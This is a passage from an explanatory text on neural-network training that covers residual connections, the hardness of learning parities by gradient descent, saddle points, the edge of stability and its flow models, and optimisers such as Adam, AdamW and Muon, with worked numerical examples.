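yⱼ = xⱼ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

RMS normalisation turns both (3, 4) and (30, 40) into (0.85, 1.13). Because a tenfold larger input gives the same output, a small change to the larger input changes the output only a tenth as much, so the normalisation's Jacobian is a tenth as large. If the weights just before the normalisation are ten times too large, this tenfold decrease cancels their tenfold increase when backpropagation multiplies the Jacobians.

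Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so that hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + F(hₖ₋₁). The Jacobian is then I + J, where I is the identity, which leaves a signal unchanged, and J is the Jacobian of F. For two layers the product is

(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁

The term I carries the error signal back intact, however small J₁ and J₂ are. In the chain of sigmoid units with residual connections, each factor lies between 1 and 1.25, so the product over twenty layers lies between 1 and 87 instead of below 10⁻¹². Residual connections therefore protect better against vanishing gradients than against exploding ones, and very deep networks also need J to be small. In 2014, the deepest successful networks had 20 to 30 layers, and adding more made even their training accuracy worse. A year later, residual connections allowed an image classifier with 152 layers to be trained.

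The position of the normalisation matters too. If it comes after the addition, its Jacobian also multiplies the identity term, and the gradient can shrink again. If it applies only to the input of F, the identity term stays intact, but the running sum can grow so large that later layers barely change it. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes this trade-off between vanishing gradients and "representation collapse", and replaces the plain addition with a gate that controls how much of each layer's output to mix in.

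Current large models combine all of these remedies, although many no longer use plain ReLU. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six open language models with 28 to 64 layers. All of them use SwiGLU, which multiplies a SiLU output by a second linear function of the same input. They also use residual connections and a form of RMSNorm, which the team calls the default in a range of frontier models. Plain RMSNorm allows a single entry in a list of d numbers to be as large as √d. To lower this limit, the team normalised within smaller groups in four of the models. The limit fell from 72 to 36 in the 32-billion-parameter model, and the team reports that training became much more stable. One model also has a gate that multiplies the output of attention. A sigmoid gate would start near 0.5 and halve both the output and the error signal passing back through it, so the team chose a function that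 starts at 1.

These remedies address problems caused by the network's depth, so they do not help when the loss itself provides little signal, for example when the rewards in RLHF barely differ between responses.

### Parity and the uninformative gradient

The standard example of an uninformative gradient is parity. The input is d bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the bits in a secret subset of positions, which is +1 if an even number of them are −1. The network has to learn to predict the label from examples. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the gradient of the loss is nearly the same for almost every secret subset.

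Their argument begins with the fact that different parities are uncorrelated. With two bits there are four possible subsets, including the empty one, whose label is always +1:

| x₁ | x₂ | Empty subset | {1} | {2} | {1, 2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Any two of the four label columns agree in exactly two of the four rows. A learner who guesses a wrong subset is right half the time, even if the guess is off by only one bit, so the score doesn't show which bits to change.

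For half the squared error, the derivative of the loss with respect to a parameter is the average over inputs of (p − y)g, where p is the network's output, y is the label and g is the derivative of p with respect to the parameter. This equals the average of pg minus the average of yg. Only the second average involves the labels, so the gradient depends on the secret subset only through the correlation between the labels and g. The result also covers common losses for yes-or-no tasks.

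Because the parities are uncorrelated, g cannot correlate strongly with many of them. Suppose g takes the values 3, 1, 1 and −1 in the four rows. Its correlations with the four label columns are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their squares add up to 3, which is also the average of g². This equality holds for any g and any number of bits. With d bits there are 2ᵈ possible targets, so the average squared correlation is the average of g² divided by 2ᵈ.

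Finally, the argument limits the size of the network's derivatives by assuming that the squared length of the list of all g values averages at most G². The variance of the gradient across randomly chosen subsets is then at most G²/2ᵈ. This bound holds for every differentiable network and every setting of its parameters.

For d = 30, the gradient typically differs between subsets by no more than about G/33,000. The sampling error of a minibatch of b examples can be around G/√b, so detecting a difference that small could take about a billion examples per step. For d = 100, the difference would be around 10⁻¹⁵G, far below the precision of 32-bit arithmetic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, more than enough to represent any parity. Accuracy fell as d increased, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable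 training time.

A nearly constant gradient does not strictly prove that training fails, because the formal proof also assumes that the algorithm receives each gradient with a tiny error. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, point out that the proof works only for certain errors chosen by an adversary, not for rounding in general. They also extend the result from the average over all inputs to finite datasets.

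The examples themselves contain plenty of information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that each noiseless example gives a linear equation modulo 2, so a computer can find the subset by solving a system of equations. For example, with bits written as 0 and 1, if the input (0, 1) has an odd label, the second bit must be in the subset. If (1, 1) also has an odd label, the first bit is not in the subset. About d examples are enough, but a gradient averages over many examples, which hides these exact constraints.

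*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) raises the related objection that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on individual inputs. Abbe and Sandon had already predicted in *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) that gradient descent could learn parities quickly from carefully chosen initial weights. Kim and Suzuki accept that the 2020 results make this possible for SGD. However, such a network starts from weights built for the purpose, while practical training starts from random ones. The theorem is therefore strong evidence against learning large random parities by ordinary training, but it does not prove that every gradient-based method would fail.

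### Sparse parities and the long plateau

The limit is much weaker if only a few bits matter. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 bits out of 50, compared with 2⁵⁰ subsets of any size, so the same theorem allows a typical difference of up to G/140. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary networks learn such sparse parities. They tested many architectures on inputs of up to 30 bits and subsets of 2 to 4 bits, with minibatches of 1 to 1,024 examples. With a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs in nearly every configuration reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. In most, accuracy stayed at chance level for a long time and then improved suddenly.

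The evidence is against this being a random search that eventually gets lucky. Random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million runs. Runs with the same initial weights but different examples also took similar amounts of time.

They explain the plateau by a small but consistent difference between the gradients of relevant and irrelevant weights. For example, suppose a single ReLU unit has five inputs, all weights equal to 1, and a loss of minus the label times the output. If the secret subset is bits 1 and 2, the label y is x₁x₂. The derivative for weight i is minus the average of y × xᵢ over all inputs, with the product replaced by zero unless at least three of the five bits are +1. For i = 1, y × x₁ = x₁x₂x₁ = x₂, because x₁² = 1. A single bit correlates fairly well with the majority of the five bits, and the derivative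 is −0.1875. For i = 3, y × x₃ is the product of three bits, which correlates only weakly with the majority, and the derivative is +0.0625. One gradient step therefore raises the two relevant weights and slightly lowers the other three, even though the unit cannot compute the parity.

In larger networks, many such steps strengthen the relevant weights while the accuracy stays near 50%. For an idealised network, Barak and colleagues proved that almost all the training time passes before the error falls below 49%. The difference between relevant and irrelevant weights shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2) for k relevant bits out of n, so the number of examples needed to detect it grows as n^(k−1). That is manageable for small k but infeasible when k is a large fraction of n, as it usually is for a random subset.

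*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) builds on this account with a theory of which features a network can learn at each stage of training. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) tests whether the plateau depends on the update rule. On problems such as those where only 3 bits out of 100 are relevant, ordinary SGD stalled for a long time before it did well on new examples. A modified rule that makes progress at the same speed along all the main directions of the gradient avoided the long delay.

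### Supervising the intermediate steps

Another way around the problem is to give the network more information than the final label. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried this with groups of small images, each showing a line that slopes up or down. The label was the parity of the slopes. With only this label, training worked for groups of one or two images but failed completely for three or more, even after 20,000 steps. When they added a loss for each image's own slope, the network learned the task within 2,500 steps.

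Kim and Suzuki applied the same idea to a one-layer transformer. A parity of 8 bits can be calculated as four products of two bits, then two products of those results, then one final product. They included all the intermediate results in the loss and supplied the correct earlier results at every step. They proved that, under these conditions, a simplified transformer learns the parity in a single gradient update. Much of the difference comes from the number of candidates, since there are about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 bits out of 64 but only 2,016 ways to choose a pair. The method requires someone to know the intermediate results, which reveal most of the solution.

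Intermediate supervision also helps when the subset is not secret. The theorem for random subsets doesn't apply to the parity of all the bits, because that is a single fixed target, but standard transformers still struggle with it. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers to write out intermediate results before the answer. Erasing those results cut accuracy on parity to 50%, no better than guessing. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much more favourable learning guarantee for this parity when the model writes out intermediate steps. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to solve it that way.

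A network that learns with intermediate steps may not need them afterwards. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can first learn a sparse parity step by step, then keep solving it as the training data omits more of the steps, until it computes the answer directly. Huang and colleagues obtained a similar result for transformers with several layers, removing a whole level of the calculation at a time. For 8 relevant bits, this takes three stages instead of seven. Training on final answers alone would have had great difficulty finding either final network. However, in related experiments on tasks such as adding numbers modulo n, Tsilivis and colleagues found that accuracy on unusual inputs fell as they removed more steps.

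Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attribute these failures to uninformative, noisy gradients rather than to local minima, points where every small move raises the loss or leaves it unchanged. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* for tree tensor networks, simplified models that can represent parities. They proved that, under a condition on the size of the parameters, every local minimum of these models is also a global one. But the loss for parity on n bits has a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although lower losses lie nearby. A small move of length r from this point lowers the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1), so with 32 bits, a move of 0.1 lowers it by at most that constant times 10⁻¹⁷. They suggest that such points could slow training enormously.

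## Why descent succeeds on losses that are not convex

A saddle point like the one in the parity loss cannot occur in a convex loss. A loss is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. On a convex loss, every point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum, so gradient descent with small enough steps cannot get stuck at a higher loss.

Neural networks lack this guarantee because their losses are not convex, but large networks usually reach a low training loss from random starting weights. Many researchers used to expect that training would often end with a high loss. A loss that is not convex can have poor local minima, where the loss is far above its lowest value, and gradient descent stops at a local minimum because the gradient there is zero. However, the existence of poor minima does not show that training runs end in them.

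### Saddle points and local minima

The loss is certainly not convex, even for a network that only multiplies its input by one weight u and then by another weight v. If the input and the target are both 1, half the squared error is

L(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)²

The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have a loss of zero, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), has a loss of 0.5. The same thing happens in larger networks. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights doesn't change the network's function, but averaging the original and swapped weights generally gives a worse network.

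Researchers can also measure the lack of convexity directly from the second derivatives of the loss, which form a matrix called the Hessian. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors, and a convex loss has no negative eigenvalues. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports persistent negative curvature in every pretraining run, for language models with up to 787 million parameters.

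In the two-weight example, (0, 0) is a saddle point. The gradient there is zero, but moving to (0.1, 0.1) lowers the loss and moving to (0.1, −0.1) raises it. Gradient descent leaves the area slowly at first. From (0.01, 0.01) with a learning rate of 0.1, both weights grow by about 10% per step, so the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.49 in the first 24 steps, but it reaches 0.002 after 60. With this learning rate, a run that starts near the saddle converges to it only if v is exactly −u, which has probability zero for a random start.

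In 2016, Jason Lee, Max Simchowitz, Michael Jordan and Benjamin Recht proved a general version of this. If every saddle point has a direction of negative curvature and the steps are small enough, gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of converging to a saddle point. The theorem doesn't limit how long the escape takes. A year later, Simon Du's group constructed losses on which gradient descent needs exponentially many steps to get past a series of saddles. Adding small random perturbations lets it escape much faster. The theorem also doesn't apply to the parity saddle for 32 bits, which is too flat to have any negative curvature.

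A rough argument suggests that saddle points should be much more common than poor minima. A point with zero gradient is a local minimum only if the loss does not curve downwards in any direction. If the loss had an independent, even chance of curving up or down in each of 100 directions, the probability that it curved up in all of them would be about 10⁻³⁰. Real curvatures are not independent, but in 2014 Yann Dauphin's group pointed to results on random functions of many variables, where almost all zero-gradient points with a high loss are saddles. The group found a similar pattern in small networks.

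Poor local minima do exist. If every ReLU unit in a hidden layer is inactive on every training example, the network can only learn to output a constant. In 2018, Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir found less obvious cases when they trained small two-layer ReLU networks to imitate another network of the same size. Some runs ended in poor minima, but adding a few extra units made this much rarer.

### Overparameterised networks

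Extra units help because they make it harder for the gradient to vanish while errors remain. The Polyak-Lojasiewicz (PL) condition expresses this precisely. If L* is the lowest possible loss, the condition requires a positive number μ such that, at every point in the region where training takes place,

½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ(L(θ) − L*)

Here ‖∇L‖² is the sum of the squares of the gradient's entries. Under this condition the gradient can be zero only where the loss is lowest, even if the loss is not convex.

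The PL condition also guarantees fast progress. *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) states the standard descent lemma: if no curvature exceeds S and the learning rate η is below 2/S, one step lowers the loss by at least η(1 − ηS/2)‖∇L‖². For η = 1/S this is ½η‖∇L‖², which under the PL condition is at least ημ(L − L*). Each step therefore multiplies the excess loss, L − L*, by at most 1 − ημ. If ημ is 0.01, a thousand steps reduce the excess more than 20,000-fold.

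In the two-weight example, ½‖∇L‖² equals (u² + v²)L, so the condition holds wherever u² + v² is at least μ. It fails only around the saddle at (0, 0).

For a network with n training examples and one output, let r be the list of its n errors and let the loss be half the sum of their squares. The gradient is Jᵀr, where J is the Jacobian of the n outputs with respect to the P parameters. Then

‖∇L‖² = rᵀ(JJᵀ)r ≥ λ‖r‖² = 2λL

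where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the n-by-n table JJᵀ. If λ stays above some positive μ, the PL condition holds. This requires at least as many parameters as examples, because λ is positive only if small parameter changes can adjust the n outputs independently of one another. Networks with more parameters than they need to fit their training data are called overparameterised. Chaoyue Liu, Libin Zhu and Mikhail Belkin argued in 2020 that sufficiently wide networks satisfy the PL condition in most of the parameter space, although their losses are typically not convex even close to a minimum.

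This account fits image classifiers better than language models in pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, well above its number of parameters, so the model could not adjust its prediction for each token independently.

### The near-linear regime

To guarantee success, a proof has to show that λ stays positive throughout training. The easiest way is to make the network so wide that each weight barely has to move. In 2018, Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that, with suitable scaling, JJᵀ stays constant during training as the width goes to infinity. The network then behaves like its linear approximation around the starting parameters θ₀:

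f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

This function is still nonlinear in the input x, but it is linear in the parameters, so its squared error is convex in them. The same year, Du's group proved that gradient descent brings the training loss of a wide enough two-layer ReLU network to zero. Their proof required a width that grew as the sixth power of the number of examples, which is at least on the order of 10¹⁸ units for 1,000 examples. Later proofs required much smaller widths.

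The main objection is that this regime leaves out feature learning. The random starting weights fix the features, which are the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀), and training only changes how the network combines them. By contrast, the network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained on family trees developed hidden units that represented nationality and generation.

Sparse parities show how severe the restriction is. With 3 relevant bits out of 50, there are 19,600 possible subsets, and their labels are all uncorrelated with one another. If a near-linear network starts with an output of zero, the function it learns is a weighted sum of one fixed function per training example. With 1,000 examples, those functions can account for at most 1,000/19,600, or about 5%, of the variance in the labels, averaged over the subsets. A wider network doesn't raise this limit. The limit doesn't apply to a network that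 learns features, because it can change its weights to pick out the relevant bits.

The difference is smaller on natural images, but it remains. In 2019, Sanjeev Arora's group calculated the exact predictions of an infinitely wide convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 77%, about 6 percentage points below that of a comparable network of ordinary width. The near-linear proofs show that gradient descent can succeed without convexity, but they describe a different kind of training from the one that makes networks useful.

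### Networks that fit random labels

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues showed that a low training loss does not guarantee accuracy on new data. They replaced the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random ones. An image classifier with about 1.6 million parameters still learned the random label of every training image, but its accuracy on new images was about 10%, the same as guessing. With the true labels and no special measures against overfitting, the same network reached about 86% on new images.

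The experiment counts against the original argument, because training succeeded even though the data contained no pattern to learn. The same network and training method fitted both sets of labels perfectly, so successful training cannot explain generalisation. For the same reason, a large network can memorise a fixed set of parity examples and still do no better than chance on new ones.

### The limit on the step size

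The guarantees so far assume small steps. The loss (w − 3)² shows what happens with larger ones. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − 2η. Starting from w = 0:

| Learning rate | Distance multiplied by | w after 1, 2 and 3 steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6, 1.08, 1.464 | Steady approach |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3, 3, 3 | Arrives in one step |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 5.4, 1.08, 4.536 | Overshoots, but converges |
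| 1 | −1 | 6, 0, 6 | Bounces forever |
| 1.1 | −1.2 | 6.6, −1.32, 8.184 | Diverges |

The second derivative of this loss is 2 everywhere. For a quadratic loss with curvature S, each step multiplies the distance by 1 − ηS. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so S must be positive and less than 2/η.

With many parameters, a quadratic loss separates into independent directions, the eigenvectors of the Hessian, and each step multiplies the error in each direction by its own factor. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, therefore limits the learning rate for the whole network. For example, the loss 0.1u² + 2v² has curvatures of 0.2 and 4, so the learning rate must be below 0.5. Even at 0.5, the error in u shrinks by only 10% per step.

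Gradient descent is unstable in directions of negative curvature at any learning rate, because a negative curvature S makes the factor 1 − ηS greater than 1. Training on a quadratic approximation of a language model's loss therefore diverges however small the steps are, as Cai and colleagues observed, while training on the real loss remains stable.

### The edge of stability

In 2021, a group led by Jeremy Cohen found that when a network is trained on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness rises until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there. Meanwhile, the loss goes up and down in the short run but keeps falling in the long run. They named this the edge of stability.

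*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows a typical run of a small vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness reached the limit of 200 after about 2,900 steps. The parameters then swung back and forth along the sharpest direction, farther each time, and the loss rose. The sharpness suddenly dropped below 200, the swings died down, and the cycle began again. On a quadratic loss, where the sharpness is constant, the run would have diverged. Around step 3,600 a second eigenvalue reached the limit, and the parameters began to swing along both directions.

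The swings themselves lower the sharpness. A loss with two parameters is enough to show how, and Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, uses one whose main terms are

L(x, y) = ½yx² − 0.01y

The loss has the shape of a valley. The parameter x is the position across it and y is the position along it. On the valley floor, where x = 0, the curvature across the valley is y, and the loss falls as y grows. Moving downhill therefore leads to a narrower, sharper part of the valley. With a learning rate of 0.3, the limit 2/η is 6.67 and the updates are

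x ← (1 − 0.3y)x

y ← y + 0.3(0.01 − ½x²)

The cycle then has four stages:

1. While x is close to zero, y rises by 0.003 per step.
2. Once y exceeds 6.67, x changes sign and grows with every step. At y = 7 the factor is −1.1, so the swings grow by 10% per step.
3. When the swings exceed 0.141 on either side, ½x² is greater than 0.01 and y starts to fall. With swings of 0.2, it falls by 0.003 per step.
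4. Once y is below 6.67, the swings shrink. When they are smaller than 0.141, y begins to rise again.

The term ½x² is the same on both sides of the valley, so the push towards a wider part has the same direction every time, while the large sideways steps cancel out.

Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee identified this mechanism for general losses. Let w̄ be the centre of the swings, u the sharpest direction, x the current displacement along it and S the sharpness. Then

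∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄)

The middle term changes sign with x and averages out. The last term does not, so gradient descent also steps down the gradient of the sharpness, with a step size of ½ηx². The usual quadratic approximation omits this effect because it holds the curvature constant.

### The central flow

The individual swings are hard to predict, especially when several directions are unstable at once. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe only the average path. Their central flow is a differential equation, in which one unit of time corresponds to one step of gradient descent. For a single unstable direction it is

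dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²(t)∇S(w)]

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Below the limit, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to ordinary gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. At the limit, they choose σ² so that the sharpness stays exactly at 2/η:

σ²(t) = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. The flow removes the part of each step that would increase the sharpness. In the valley example, ⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ is 0.01 and ‖∇S‖² is 1, so σ² is 0.02. This gives swings of 0.141, the size at which y stops changing. When there are several unstable directions, a covariance matrix replaces σ².

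Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on several kinds of network. It stayed close to the real path of the parameters over thousands of steps, whereas gradient flow drifted from that path once the sharpness reached the limit. The central flow also predicted the size of the swings and the average training loss, which is higher than the loss at the centre by σ²/η. The loss along the central flow never rises, so training makes steady progress even when the measured loss rises and falls.

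The learning rate influences which solution training finds. A higher rate speeds up training, but it also lowers the limit 2/η on sharpness and so excludes sharper regions. In the two-weight example, every point with uv = 1 is a minimum, and its sharpness is u² + v². With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1), where the sharpness is 2, but not at (10, 0.1), where it is about 100.

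Cohen and colleagues derived the theory informally and rely on experiments to support it. It applies to training on the full dataset, while almost all practical training uses minibatches. Simulating the flow takes so much computation that they could test it only on small networks and datasets. The theory is less accurate for very high learning rates, for networks with ReLU units, and for cross-entropy, the type of loss that language models use.

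### Timescales, rod flow and edge flow

Work in 2026 has strengthened the theoretical support for the central flow and extended it. Berthier derives it for losses of the form g + εh, where g forms a sharp valley and the small term εh slopes along it. The parameters jump across the valley at every step, the sharpness rises and falls over roughly 1/√ε steps, and the position along the valley changes over roughly 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, these timescales are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε approaches zero, the path converges to the central flow. Berthier's method matches terms of equal size without bounding the error, so he presents the results as well-supported conjectures rather than theorems.

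The derivation also explains a pattern in real networks. With one unstable direction, the swings can settle to a constant size that balances the rise in sharpness. With two or more, swings along a single direction generally cannot balance the rise in all of them, so the fluctuations continue. Berthier also found that the central flow fails when his example lacks its small slope across the valley. Without that slope, x shrinks almost to zero on the way to the limit. By the time the swings are large enough to matter, y is far above 6.67, and the run diverges.

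Two other models keep the rise and fall of the sharpness instead of averaging it out. Rod flow, which Regis and Chewi introduced in February 2026, treats two successive positions as the ends of a rod and follows its midpoint and extent. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, follows the centre, direction and size of the swings with three equations. The equation for the size is

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

with one step of gradient descent taking η units of time. In the valley example at y = 7, this gives growth of 10.5% per step, close to the true 10%.

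| Model | What it follows | How the sharpness stays near 2/η |
|---|---|---|
| Central flow | Average position | The equation enforces the limit |
| Rod flow | Midpoint and extent of a rod between successive positions | Results from the feedback between swings and sharpness |
| Edge flow | Centre, direction and size of the swings | Results from the same feedback |

Edge flow is also much easier to simulate than the central flow. Each step of its coarsest version takes about three times as much computation as a gradient descent step. Marion notes that the original rod flow failed to reproduce the first cycles after the sharpness reached the limit.

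Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, corrected this in November. They derive both flows from a single function of two positions:

L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

The gradient of this function is zero exactly where gradient descent either stays at one point or alternates between two points, w and w′. For example, on (w − 3)² with a learning rate of 1, gradient descent started at 0 alternates between 0 and 6. Averaging rod flow over the cycles of rising and falling sharpness gives the central flow.

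The same approach works for Adam, which averages past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. With a common setting for the averaging, the limit on the sharpness after Adam's rescaling is 38/η instead of 2/η. Regis and Chewi tested the new flows on three networks with between 30,000 and 160,000 parameters, using 5,000 images. The flows followed Adam's path 20 to 30 times as closely as the ordinary continuous approximation did on two of the networks, and about six times as closely on the third. These tests still used the full dataset at every step, and Regis and Chewi have not proved how far the flows can stray from the real path.

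Cai and colleagues studied a realistic case, language models trained with minibatches and AdamW, a variant of Adam. They compared the real training with training on a quadratic approximation of the loss, after correcting for negative curvature. In one example, training on the approximation was stable at the actual learning rate but diverged when they raised the rate by 20%, so the real run was close to the limit of stability. Most of their runs were close to this limit, except when the learning rate had decayed to a low value or the minibatches were small.

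### Why the sharpness rises

All these models explain why the sharpness stops rising near the limit, but they assume the rise itself. Cohen and colleagues say the rise has no theoretical explanation.

Simple cases suggest that growing weights are part of the answer. In the two-weight run from (0.01, 0.01), the sharpness starts at about 1, falls to about 0.5, and then rises to 2 as the weights grow to fit the target. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) reports a similar pattern in larger networks, where the weights shrink early in training and then grow, and the sharpness falls and rises with them. For a simplified two-layer network, it approximates the sharpness by taking the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector, squaring the two factors, and adding them. In the two-weight example, this sum is u² + v².

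The rise in sharpness is also connected to feature learning. In the near-linear regime JJᵀ is constant, so with a squared-error loss the sharpness barely changes. A large increase therefore suggests that the network has left that regime. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) also makes this connection and lists proofs of rising sharpness for two-layer linear networks. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that, with suitable starting weights, the sharpness of one very small classifier rises at every step until it passes 2/η. None of these proofs covers a realistic network.

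Experiments have narrowed down what makes the sharpness rise. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that it rises more with larger datasets, deeper networks and larger minibatches. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained the same networks with ten optimisers and a wide range of learning rates. The sharpness ended below its starting value at low rates and above it at intermediate rates. Once they adjusted the learning rates for each optimiser's overall scale, the sharpness curves for different optimisers almost coincided until the runs reached the edge of stability. The curves still differed between architectures, which suggests that the rise comes from the network and its loss rather than from the optimiser.

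*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) explains that sharpness is difficult to measure in large models because the standard methods multiply the Hessian by a vector many times for each estimate. Berthier considers it largely an open question why the losses of deep networks form sharp valleys.

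## From gradient to update: optimisers and sudden training failures

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. For large networks, it typically averages the gradient over recent steps, and usually rescales it, instead of subtracting the raw gradient from the weights. A schedule also changes the learning rate during the run. These techniques make large models much faster to train, but the rescaling in Adam, the most common family of optimisers, also contributes to sudden failures that can ruin a long run.

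### Momentum, Adam and AdamW

Momentum keeps a running sum m of past gradients, in which older gradients count for less, and steps along that sum:

m ← βm + g

θ ← θ − ηm

Here g is the minibatch's gradient, and β is often 0.9. If the gradient stays the same, m grows to 1/(1 − β) = 10 times the gradient's size. If the gradient changes sign at every step, m settles at 1/(1 + β) times the gradient's size, or about half. On the loss 0.1u² + 2v², momentum therefore speeds up the slow progress along u and damps the jumps back and forth along v. It also averages out some of the minibatch noise.

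Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, also gives each parameter its own step size. It keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Dividing m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ at step t corrects this and gives m̂ and v̂. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

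On the first step, m̂ = g and v̂ = g², so a parameter moves by about η whether its gradient is 0.001 or 10. Later, the step depends on how consistent the gradient is. If the gradient alternates between +1 and −1, v̂ stays at 1 while m̂ shrinks to about 0.05, and the parameter moves by only about 0.05η per step.

AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

θ ← θ − η(m̂/(√v̂ + ε) + λθ)

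The older method added the decay term λθ to the gradient before Adam's rescaling. Adam then divided the decay by √v̂ too, so weights with large gradients shrank less than others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends AdamW for language models for this reason.

### Muon

Adam treats a table of weights as a list of unrelated numbers. Muon, which Keller Jordan's group published in 2024, works on the table as a whole. For example, suppose a layer's first gradient is a matrix with the rows (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5). Multiplying it by the input (1, 1) gives (10, 10), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1). A plain gradient step therefore changes the layer's response to the first input ten times as much as its response to the second. The three optimisers compare as follows, leaving out the learning rate:

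| Optimiser | Rows of the first update | Change along (1, 1) | Change along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (5.5, 4.5), (4.5, 5.5) | 10 | 1 |
| Adam | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon, if exact | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Any matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V preserve lengths and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the stretch factors, called singular values. In the example, these are 10 and 1. Muon applies momentum and then replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, in which every singular value is 1. This step, called orthogonalising the matrix, prevents a few strong directions from dominating the update.

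Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon uses Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. It divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries to get X, and then usually repeats this step five times:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

In the example, five rounds turn the singular values 10 and 1 into 0.70 and 0.71, which are almost equal, though not exactly 1.

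*MONA* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the full update as W ← W − η(γO + λW), where O is the orthogonalised matrix and γ is 0.2 times the square root of the table's longer side. The entries of γO then have a typical size of about 0.2, similar to an AdamW update. Muon usually handles only the weight tables inside the attention and feed-forward layers, and AdamW updates everything else, including the output layer. For its own tables, Muon stores one running average per weight instead of AdamW's two, which halves the optimiser's memory (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026).

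### Clipping, warmup and decay

Gradient clipping limits the length of the gradient before the optimiser uses it. If the length ‖g‖ exceeds a threshold c, clipping multiplies the gradient by c/‖g‖. With a threshold of 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and keeps its direction. Adam's rescaling would cancel a constant factor applied to every gradient, so clipping mainly prevents one unusual batch from dominating Adam's running averages.

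Warmup raises the learning rate gradually from almost zero. At the start of training, Adam's averages are computed from only a few gradients, but its first steps are full-sized. Warmup keeps the parameters from moving far while those estimates are poor.

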